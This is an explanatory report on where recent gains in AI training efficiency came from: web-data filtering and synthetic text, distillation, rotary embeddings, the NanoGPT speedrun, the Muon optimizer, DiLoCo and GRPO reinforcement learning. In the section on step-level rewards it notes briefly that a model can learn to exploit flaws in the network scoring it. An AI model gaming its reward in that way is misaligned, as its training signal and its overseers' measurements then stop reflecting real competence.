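To find pages that are merely similar, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a method called MinHash. It splits each page into overlapping runs of five words and calculates 112 codes from them. The chance that two pages share a given code equals s, the fraction of all their distinct runs that appear in both. The program sorts the codes into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all the codes in any group match. The probability of that is

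1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75 and over 99.9% when s is 0.9.

Removing more duplicates does not always help. When the FineWeb team, at the company Hugging Face, removed duplicates across 96 snapshots, it discarded up to 90% of the data in the oldest ones, but models trained on the result barely improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining tenth was worse training material than the discarded data, with more ads and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better, which the team learned by training models on both versions.

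### A classifier filter step by step

The cleaned dataset, FineWeb, contains 15 trillion tokens. Penedo and colleagues then selected its most educational pages to make a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu:

1. They had Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions emphasised school-level knowledge, so that the model would not favour highly technical pages.
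2. A small existing model turned each page into a list of numbers representing its content. Using 410,000 of the graded pages, the team fitted a linear formula that predicts the grade from these numbers.
3. They tested the formula on the other 50,000 pages. It scored 82% on F1, a measure that falls when a filter keeps bad pages or drops good ones.
4. They applied the formula to all of FineWeb, rounded the predicted grades and kept pages with at least 3. A page with a predicted grade of 2.6 stayed and one with 2.4 did not. This took 6,000 hours of H100 time and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

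The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. The filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was still better at predicting ordinary web text, including Reddit posts.

If the graded pages averaged 1,000 tokens, processing them with Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or a little over two hours on eight H100s at rated speed. Training the model on about 15 trillion tokens had taken Meta roughly 100,000 times as much, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule.

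### Mixing sources and saving the best text for last

Developers often add sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers to web text. Whether this helps depends on the web text. Li and colleagues found that such additions raised the score of C4, an older web dataset, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of their own strictly filtered dataset from 31.1 to 29.9.

Data annealing means switching to the best text near the end of training, while the learning rate falls. The model has little training left in which to forget what it learns from this text, and a developer needs less of it than for a whole run. The DataComp-LM team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on web text, code and mathematics, then switched to a mix of 70% very strictly filtered web text and 30% mathematics. They ran this last stage twice, once for 200 billion tokens and once for 270 billion, and averaged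 the two models. The final model scored 64% on MMLU, compared with 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much training compute. The DataComp-LM model was weaker than Llama 3 8B at code and mathematics.

### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers can also have a model write new training text. For *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write nearly a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. Models tend to repeat themselves when given similar requests, so the team varied the topics, intended readers and function names. They also had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 samples of existing code and trained a classifier on the grades, which selected another 6 billion tokens.

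The resulting model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters. Training it took about four days on eight A100s and used 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 6ND rule. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. StarCoder, an open model trained with more than 200 times the compute, solved 33.6%. Much of phi-1's score came from training on the exercises, which have the same format as the test. Before that training, the model scored 29%, still a strong result for so little compute.

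Filtering helped even without synthetic text. A model with 350 million parameters scored 12.2% after training on 200 billion tokens of unfiltered code, while a model of the same size scored 17.7% after training on fewer than 80 billion tokens from the filtered set.

The phi-1 figure leaves out the compute GPT-3.5 used to write the synthetic training text. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing 1.2 billion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about as much as training phi-1. Training GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters, took nearly 800 times that. For the next model, phi-1.5, Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text based on 20,000 topics. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) emphasises that choosing the topics and finding gaps in the model's knowledge took repeated effort as well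 as computing power.

Smaller models can also write training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used models such as Mistral-7B to write textbook chapters about random keywords from Common Crawl. A model with 7 billion parameters could write 20 billion tokens with 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or ten hours on eight H100s at rated speed.

Training on a larger model's text is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". In the original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a training text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. In ordinary training, the only target for that position is "Canberra". A teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and every other token close to zero. The student then trains to minimise

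−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ and sᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token i. The student also learns that "Sydney" is a more plausible answer than "banana", so each token provides more information. DistilBERT learned from BERT's probabilities in this way. Outsiders often cannot get the full probabilities of a commercial model, so they train on its text instead, as Microsoft did for phi-1 and as other groups later did for small reasoning models.

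### Data gains compared with recipe gains

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han described an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that separated the effects of better data and better model recipes. A recipe includes the architecture, the rule for updating parameters, their starting values and the learning-rate schedule. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was Ultra-FineWeb, a selection from FineWeb.

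The researchers trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain in compute efficiency was 12.0-fold for data and 3.7-fold for recipes. A model trained on the 2025 dataset could therefore match the score of one trained on the 2019 dataset with a twelfth of the compute.

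Patel and Han consider the gains from better recipes and better datasets mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But independent compute gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to about 44-fold. When they changed both the recipe and the dataset, they measured a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so the compute gains evidently overlap.

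The largest budget equals about 20 minutes on eight H100s at rated speed, and Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold in larger models. Many recipe changes, such as those that keep training stable, are valuable mainly because they make larger runs possible. Data quality may matter more in small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must repeat it many times during training. And because Patel and Han tuned few settings besides the learning rate, they consider the recipe gain more uncertain than its error bars indicate.

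The choice of benchmarks probably also favours data. The Pile, which includes patents, legal opinions and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, presumably because such text is little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. Ultra-FineWeb's developers used nine of the ten OLMES benchmarks to evaluate their dataset.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports the warning about scale. Its experiments suggest that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered text works better than training on text selected by any existing filter. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, that might happen at around 10³⁰ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Filtering would therefore remain useful at current scales, and small labs would gain the most from it.

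Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued in 2025 that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really data progress. Epoch AI considers his argument the best case for that view. Millidge's evidence includes the shift from barely edited web pages to processed and often synthetic text aimed at particular tasks, the success of the phi models, and the money companies pay for data. One supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Such spending shows that companies value data, but not how much compute it saves. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

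The Patel and Han experiment partly supports Millidge, since data accounted for the larger gain. But that gain was only 1.51-fold a year, well below the roughly threefold annual progress that Ho and colleagues estimated. If data explains most of that progress, much of the gain must come from kinds of data the experiment did not test, such as synthetic text or newly collected human writing. Researchers also cannot assume that data explains all the progress that architecture does not. Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the MIT study that compared transformers with LSTMs, has said that the study does not make that claim.

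### The compute behind the public datasets

| Dataset | Developers | Reported compute | Role of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet, 2019 | Facebook | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | None |
| phi-1, 2023 | Microsoft | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the main model | Wrote textbooks and exercises, graded code |
| FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, 2024 | Hugging Face | 80,000 H100-hours | Graded pages for FineWeb-Edu |
| DataComp-LM, 2024 | Universities, nonprofits and companies | 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP | Wrote some examples of good text |
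| Ultra-FineWeb, 2025 | ModelBest, Tsinghua and Soochow universities | 110 H100-hours per test | Graded and wrote some examples |

CCNet needed only a small model and a few test runs. It ranks pages by how well a simple statistical model trained on Wikipedia predicts their words, and processes a snapshot in about nine hours on 5,000 CPU cores. To test the dataset, Wenzek and colleagues trained eight BERT models for up to two days each on 16 V100 chips. Barnett's figure is what those chips could do in that time at full rated speed, so the real total was probably several times lower.

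FineWeb and DataComp-LM needed many more tests. FineWeb trained over 70 models, which would have taken eight H100s 14 months. DataComp-LM ran 416 experiments. Barnett, who labels this work academic, underestimates its total compute. Training the final model took 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and ten of the larger test runs took another 5.7 × 10²². Those alone add up to 1.65 × 10²³ FLOP.

A small lab could have found much of this with less compute. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data at several model sizes. Scores at 1.4 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.96 with scores at 7 billion. One run at 1.4 billion takes 30 hours on eight H100s, so testing all ten methods would take less than two weeks. Scores at 400 million parameters, where a run takes a little over three hours, still had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion.

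Very short tests can mislead, however. In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on one benchmark after 8 billion training tokens, but FineWeb was ahead on that benchmark and two others after 380 billion. They developed a test that uses less compute by adding the candidate text to the last part of a nearly finished billion-parameter model's training. This takes about 110 H100-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Preparing the nearly finished model takes about 13,000 hours at the same speed, so a lab that has to train its own saves compute only after about a dozen tests.

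Ultra-FineWeb, the dataset behind the twelvefold gain, combines work from several kinds of organisation. A nonprofit collected the pages, Hugging Face cleaned them, and a Chinese company working with two universities filtered them. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on real textbooks, selected web pages, pages that language models had graded, and educational text that language models had written. Larger models therefore contributed to the twelvefold gain, even though Patel and Han did not test synthetic training text.

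The DataComp-LM experiments give some idea of what a lab could do without text written by a model like GPT-4. Their classifier, a small program called fastText, compares the words and word pairs on a page with examples of good text. When the examples came from Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit, the model trained on the selected text scored 37.5, barely above the 36.9 of a dataset made without such a classifier. The score rose to 41.0 when the examples were instead popular Reddit explanations and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. Some of that improvement may have come from the Reddit posts, which people wrote.

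## Contributions from open-source communities and small startups

Rotary position embedding came from a company in Shenzhen, and the Muon optimizer came from an online contest among programmers. Eight chips were enough for the first experiments with either, and developers of some of the largest open models have since adopted both. Other small groups adapted large companies' published work to run over ordinary internet connections or on home computers.

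### Rotary position embedding

The 2017 transformer marks each token's position by adding numbers to the token's embedding. In early 2021 Jianlin Su of Zhuiyi Technology proposed rotating the queries and keys instead. He first described the idea in blog posts in Chinese. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then presented it with experiments.

Suppose a query consists of only two numbers, x₁ and x₂. At position m, the method turns it by an angle of mθ:

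(x₁ cos mθ − x₂ sin mθ, x₁ sin mθ + x₂ cos mθ)

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates a query at position m by mθ and a key at position n by nθ. Their attention score depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation preserves their lengths and changes the angle by (m − n)θ, so the positions affect the score only through the distance m − n.

If the query and the key are both (1, 0) and θ is 30°, a query at position 5 turns by 150° and a key at position 3 by 90°. The angle between them is 60°, so the score is cos 60°, or 0.5. At positions 105 and 103 both turn much further, but the angle between them and the score stay the same. A network can therefore learn a pattern such as "look two words back" once and use it anywhere in a text.

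Real queries are longer, often 128 numbers. The method splits them into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. For a query of d numbers, pair i turns by

θᵢ = 10,000^(−2(i−1)/d)

radians per token. With 128 numbers, the fastest pair completes a circle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000.

Su and colleagues ran all their experiments on two cloud servers with four V100 chips each. Barnett puts the total at 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in under three and a half hours at rated speed. The results were modest. English-to-German translation improved from 27.3 to 27.5 BLEU. On six standard language tests, the new model beat Google's BERT on three and lost on three. That comparison is doubtful because the BERT scores match those Google published for the official test sets, while Su and colleagues scored their own model on validation sets.

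The method seemed to work better on long documents. In a test of matching similar Chinese legal cases, the model's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.8% when it could read 1,024 tokens of each case instead of 512. Su and colleagues said they could not fully explain why their model learned faster than others.

### How EleutherAI tested and spread the method

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers who organised online, read Su's blog posts and tried the method in their own code. Its *Rotary Embeddings*, from April 2021, compares the method with GPT-3's learned positions and the relative positions in Google's T5. The table gives the final losses, which are comparable only within a column because the two models were trained on different datasets.

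| Position method | About 125 million parameters | About 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions | 2.809 | 2.240 |
| T5's relative positions | 2.801 | 2.223 |
| Rotary | 2.759 | 2.173 |

The larger rotary model learned about 30% faster than the one with learned positions and 10% to 20% faster than the one that used T5's method. Rotation added only 1% to 3% to the running time. By the 6ND rule, these six runs took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly three times Barnett's figure for the original paper. A small lab could still easily have done them, and they gave much clearer evidence than Zhuiyi's own tests.

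EleutherAI added rotary position embedding to four public codebases and explained it in English, saying it wanted to bring the method to academics outside China. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a core component of transformers for language, images and 3D data. Chen, Yue and colleagues, who work at Huawei and Nanyang Technological University, rewrote the rotation as matrix multiplications so that it runs faster on AI chips. Sanderson and colleagues count rotary embedding among the methods that help at every scale, which fits EleutherAI's similar results at two model sizes.

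### Stretching models to longer texts

When a model trains on texts of 4,096 tokens, its slowest pair turns through only about 27°. On a longer text, the pair reaches angles that did not occur in training, and the model's predictions deteriorate badly.

In 2023, researchers at Meta and a hobbyist known online as kaiokendev independently found position interpolation, a simple way to extend the length of text a language model can handle. To double the length, the program halves every position number, so token 8,000 is encoded as position 4,000. This also halves the distance between neighbouring tokens, which makes them harder to distinguish.

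Another hobbyist, who posted on Reddit as bloc97, suggested raising the 10,000 in the formula for θ instead. The fastest pair still turns by one radian per token, so the program still separates neighbouring tokens clearly, while the slowest pair slows down the most. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of the startup Nous Research refined this idea with two other researchers in YaRN. *Understanding RoPE* explains that YaRN treats fast and slow pairs separately and also adjusts the scale of the attention scores.

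The YaRN team extended Meta's Llama 2 models by training them further on about 0.1% as much text as Meta had used. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this took on the order of 10²⁰ FLOP. Barnett estimates that Meta used 1.0 × 10²² FLOP for its own work on raising RoPE's base frequency above 10,000, which Llama 3 builds on. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Meta trained complete long-text models and ran many comparisons. Hobbyists could test such changes only because Meta had released the original models.

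### A contest to train GPT-2 quickly

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a program that trained a model to match the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight H100s. Keller Jordan turned this into a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's project page, lists the rules. Contestants must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb as fast as possible on the same hardware. They may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. Because results vary by chance between identical runs, they must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

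| Date | Record, in minutes | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Rotary embedding and a better learning rate |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 | Several architecture changes |
| November 2024 | 5.0 | A faster attention program that covers longer texts |
| January 2025 | 3.0 | Many small changes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2.3 | Many small changes |
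| March 2026 | 1.43 | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes from an AI system |

The autumn 2025 figure comes from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. For June 2026, Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) reproduces a post in which Yiping Wang credits an AI system from the company Recursive with cutting the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. The new program runs 35 times as fast as the starting one.

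By early 2025, contestants needed 0.73 billion training tokens instead of 10 billion. This 14-fold reduction accounts for nearly all of the 15-fold speedup up to then, so the speedup came mostly from models learning more from each token rather than from processing tokens faster.

Much of this progress was catching up with published research. In April 2026, METR (2026) classified 77 records by 36 contributors, with help from an AI coding tool. Ideas that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented a factor of 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but about a third of the later records used new ideas. The records omit failed attempts, so the classification cannot show how many ideas contestants tried for each success.

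The contest takes little compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a 77-second run costs about 35 cents, excluding a few minutes of untimed preparation. Skilled labour costs far more. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contributors in July and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400. Even a hundred trial runs of 86 seconds, each with five minutes of preparation, would cost less than $200. The labour estimate is rough, but even if it were ten times too high, the labour would still cost more than those runs.

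METR also had AI agents try to improve on the record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, while the apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The better agents were more cost-effective than people on budgets up to about $3,000, but less cost-effective on larger ones. Running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most attempts, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to four eight-chip machines.

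The startup Prime Intellect ran agents on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 runs, it concluded that the agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods but depended on people for new ideas. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 18 models. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, at 2,726 steps, compared with 3,018 for Opus 4.8. The gap suggests that agents have been improving quickly at this kind of work.

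### How Muon works

AdamW adjusts every parameter separately. Muon treats all the parameters in a matrix together. Any matrix of proposed changes is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A few strong directions often dominate, and the network then learns little along the weak ones. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths roughly equal, which is known as orthogonalising the update. In symbols, if the running average of the gradients is

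G = USVᵀ

where S holds the strengths, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ.

Calculating U and V exactly would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down so that no strength exceeds 1 and repeats the following step five times:

X → 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

This takes only matrix multiplications and additions, which suit a GPU. It leaves the directions alone and changes each strength s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. If a matrix has two directions with strengths of 3 and 0.1, they change as follows:

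| | After scaling | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Weak direction | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.69 | 1.13 |

The strengths never settle at exactly 1. Jordan and the other contestants chose these coefficients because they raise small strengths quickly, and found that the remaining variation did little harm. In the contest, Muon needed about a third fewer training examples than Adam and used less memory, while adding less than 2% to the running time.

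The idea came from academic research. Jeremy Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of his paper with Laker Newhouse, which suggested using this kind of repeated multiplication to run an older optimizer called Shampoo. Jordan worked out many of the details in an earlier contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. According to PyPI's *Muon optimizer*, Muon cut the time needed to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. Jordan could therefore test a variation in seconds, using less than 10¹⁵ FLOP at the A100's rated speed.

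### Muon in large models

Jordan's group used the contest's methods from October 2024 to train a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to the level of the largest GPT-2. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program. The 2.5-fold reduction came from Muon and several other changes.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, provided stronger evidence. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. About 3 billion parameters are active for each token, so the run took about 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule. That is about 190,000 times as much as a contest run in early 2025, and would take eight H100s five months at their rated speed.

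Moonshot had to make two changes. It added weight decay, as in AdamW, and rescaled the updates for each matrix. In an orthogonalised matrix with A rows and B columns, a typical entry is about 1/√max(A, B), so larger matrices get smaller changes to each parameter. Moonshot therefore multiplied the update by

0.2 × √max(A, B)

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this rescaling raises the typical entry of the update from 1/64 to 0.2, about the same as in an AdamW update. PyTorch now includes Muon with the rescaling as an option, so developers can reuse the learning rate they tuned for AdamW. Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2 and another large Chinese model, GLM-4.5, also used Muon. Jianlin Su, the inventor of rotary embedding, had joined Moonshot by then and wrote an explanation of why the company chose Muon.

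Adoption by a large lab does not show how much compute Muon saves. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10% to 15% fewer tokens than AdamW in models with 100 million to 4 billion parameters, and that this advantage held or grew with larger batches. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tuned each optimizer carefully before comparing them, because a badly tuned baseline makes any rival look better. In one series of runs with 130 million parameters, changing one setting in Muon's learning-rate schedule raised the loss from 3.296 to 3.334. The gain from the best optimizers fell from about 1.4-fold in the smallest models to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. *Muon*, a set of reading notes on the method, reports a projection that the advantage would disappear at around 7 billion parameters.

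Larger experiments have not confirmed that Muon's advantage over AdamW disappears. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the two optimizers on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, at about 5 × 10²² FLOP each. Muon matched or beat AdamW on standard benchmarks, and its results kept improving with batch size while AdamW's did not. Large labs use large batches to keep many chips busy, so they may benefit from Muon even if its advantage at a fixed batch size is small. However, these were hybrid models with 3 billion and 8 billion active parameters, and a higher benchmark score does not translate directly into compute saved.

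Some inefficiencies also do not show up in a short contest. *Dion* (2025) considers a training run like that of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. In theory, Muon would add only 0.5% to the computation, but the existing program for spreading Muon's work over many chips repeats the same work on many of them.

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found a separate problem that appears after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, they pretrained some models with Muon and others with AdamW, then fine-tuned them for particular uses. With enough pretraining data, the AdamW models performed better after fine-tuning, and in larger models the reversal happened at fewer tokens per parameter. The contest could not have shown this because it stops at a pretraining loss of 3.28. Muon probably saves compute in large pretraining runs, but less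 than its contest results suggest.

### Training over the internet with DiLoCo

With ordinary data parallelism, machines training a model with 10 billion parameters would exchange 40 gigabytes of gradients (four bytes per parameter) after every step. This would take over five minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second, so chips in different cities would be idle nearly all the time.

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately on its own text, typically for hundreds of "inner" steps with AdamW. In the "outer" step, the groups average their changes from the starting point and use that average to update the shared model. Every group then continues from the new version.

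If one parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average change is −0.08, and simple averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer step also has momentum, so it moves the parameter further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. With eight groups and 500 inner steps per round, the DeepMind team matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, though its largest model had only 400 million parameters.

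Prime Intellect rebuilt the method as open-source software and used it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. Thirty independent contributors supplied the machines, with up to 14 connected at once across three continents. The groups communicated every 100 steps and sent one byte per parameter instead of four, which cut the traffic 400-fold. Over the connection above, they would spend 80 seconds communicating for every 100 steps, or less than a second per step.

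By the 6ND rule, the run took 6 × 10²² FLOP, or nearly three months on eight H100s at rated speed. The model was the largest anyone had trained this way at the time, but the largest frontier runs of 2025 used at least 170 times as much compute. Each group must also have enough memory to hold the whole model. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 160 gigabytes, which fits in a machine with eight H100s, but one with 70 billion needs 1,120 gigabytes, which does not. Barnett warns that progress in distributed training could undermine limits on large training runs and recommends measuring how much compute it takes to develop these methods.

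### Running models on home computers

In March 2023, two weeks after Meta introduced its LLaMA models, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that runs them on an ordinary laptop. It needs no separate GPU, and it stores parameters in compressed formats. One early format stores each parameter as a 4-bit number to be multiplied by a 16-bit scale that 32 parameters share. That comes to (32 × 4 + 16)/32, or 4.5 bits per parameter.

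Compression reduces a model with 7 billion parameters from 14 gigabytes to 3.9. The model also generates text faster, because the computer has to read every parameter from memory for each new token. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could generate at most 7 tokens a second with the 16-bit version and 25 with the compressed one. Gerganov needed only his own computer to test this.

This work mainly affects who can use a model once a company has released it. None of it reduces the compute needed to train a model. Many hobbyists who experimented with longer texts ran their models at home.

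### What these groups depended on

Released models mattered most for llama.cpp and for methods of extending context length. The developers of both would have had little to work on if Meta had kept LLaMA private. The inventors of rotary embedding, Muon and DiLoCo did not need anyone else's trained model, because they trained small ones from scratch. They relied on published ideas, and contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun made their fastest progress with ideas that others had already tested.

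The volunteers also needed someone to provide chips. Google and the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI access to the chips it used to train GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two early models with rotary embedding. Training INTELLECT-1 took over a hundred H100s, supplied by many contributors. By contrast, the GPT-2 contest requires only eight H100s for a few minutes, which anyone can rent.

Large labs were most important for proving that a method was worth using. EleutherAI could make a good case for rotary embedding with less than 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, because the benefit was about the same at both model sizes it tried. Muon's benefit seemed to change with model size, so developers had reason to wait for Moonshot's run. But a large lab developed DiLoCo on small models, and a startup showed that it worked at 25 times the size.

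## How reinforcement learning for reasoning was developed

Since 2024, developers have made language models much better at mathematics and programming by having them practise on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented example. Its training algorithm first appeared in work on a model with 7 billion parameters, and a small lab could have repeated that work. But R1 started from DeepSeek-V3's base model, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and DeepSeek's first attempts with much smaller models failed.

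### Learning from checked answers

The model gets a question and writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, followed by a final answer. A program then calculates a reward. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Nobody has to grade the reasoning. A training step then makes the model more likely to write chains like the successful ones and less likely to write chains like the others.

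Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sets the strength of this push by comparing several attempts at the same question. If the attempts earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model tries to calculate 17 × 24 four times and gets the right answer, 408, only once. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4) = 0.433.

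| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 368 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token of attempt 1 gets a weight of 1.73, including those in any clumsy steps. If three attempts had been right, each would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so the rarer outcome always gets the weight further from zero. If all four attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

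GRPO also limits how far one lucky attempt can change the model. The program calculates ρ, the probability that the updated model would write the attempt divided by the probability before the update. It then maximises the smaller of

ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where clip keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2, the model gains nothing further from attempt 1 once it has become 20% more likely to write it. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

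### Where the pieces came from

Methods that adjust a network in proportion to a reward are much older than language models. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites an early one that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In 2017 John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which GRPO modifies. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward that a partly written answer will earn, and bases the advantage on how the result compares with the prediction. Training with Adam usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, so a second network of 7 billion parameters needs 112 gigabytes, more than one H100 holds. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the second network's prediction.

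Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in 2022, gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer and requires no training. A model with 540 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write 300 tokens on each of 1,000 questions. Eight H100s could do this in 40 seconds at their rated speed if the model fitted in their memory. But the technique works better in larger models, so its inventors benefited from having a large one.

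A model can also answer a question many times and take a majority vote. According to Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, this raised the score of Google's Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%. The benefit levelled off before 100 attempts.

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google introduced STaR, a method similar to the later GRPO. The model writes chains of thought, a program keeps those that lead to the right answer, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. Unlike GRPO, STaR does not learn from the chains that lead to wrong answers.

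*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, an experiment a small lab could have run. Training on successful answers worked clearly better when they came from the continually updated model than when they came from the original one. GRPO, which also trains on unsuccessful answers, worked better still.

Other researchers tried to reward each step of the reasoning. In 2023 an OpenAI team trained a network to score each step and used it to choose the best of many attempts. According to the online guide *Test-time compute*, a version of GPT-4 scored 78.2% on MATH this way. The approach needs reliable judgments of each step, and Shao and colleagues note that about 20% of the labels in a carefully annotated public dataset were wrong. DeepSeek later tried step scores for R1 and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to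 define a step or judge whether one was correct, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in the network that scores it.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, when given one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%. With 1,000 attempts per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%.

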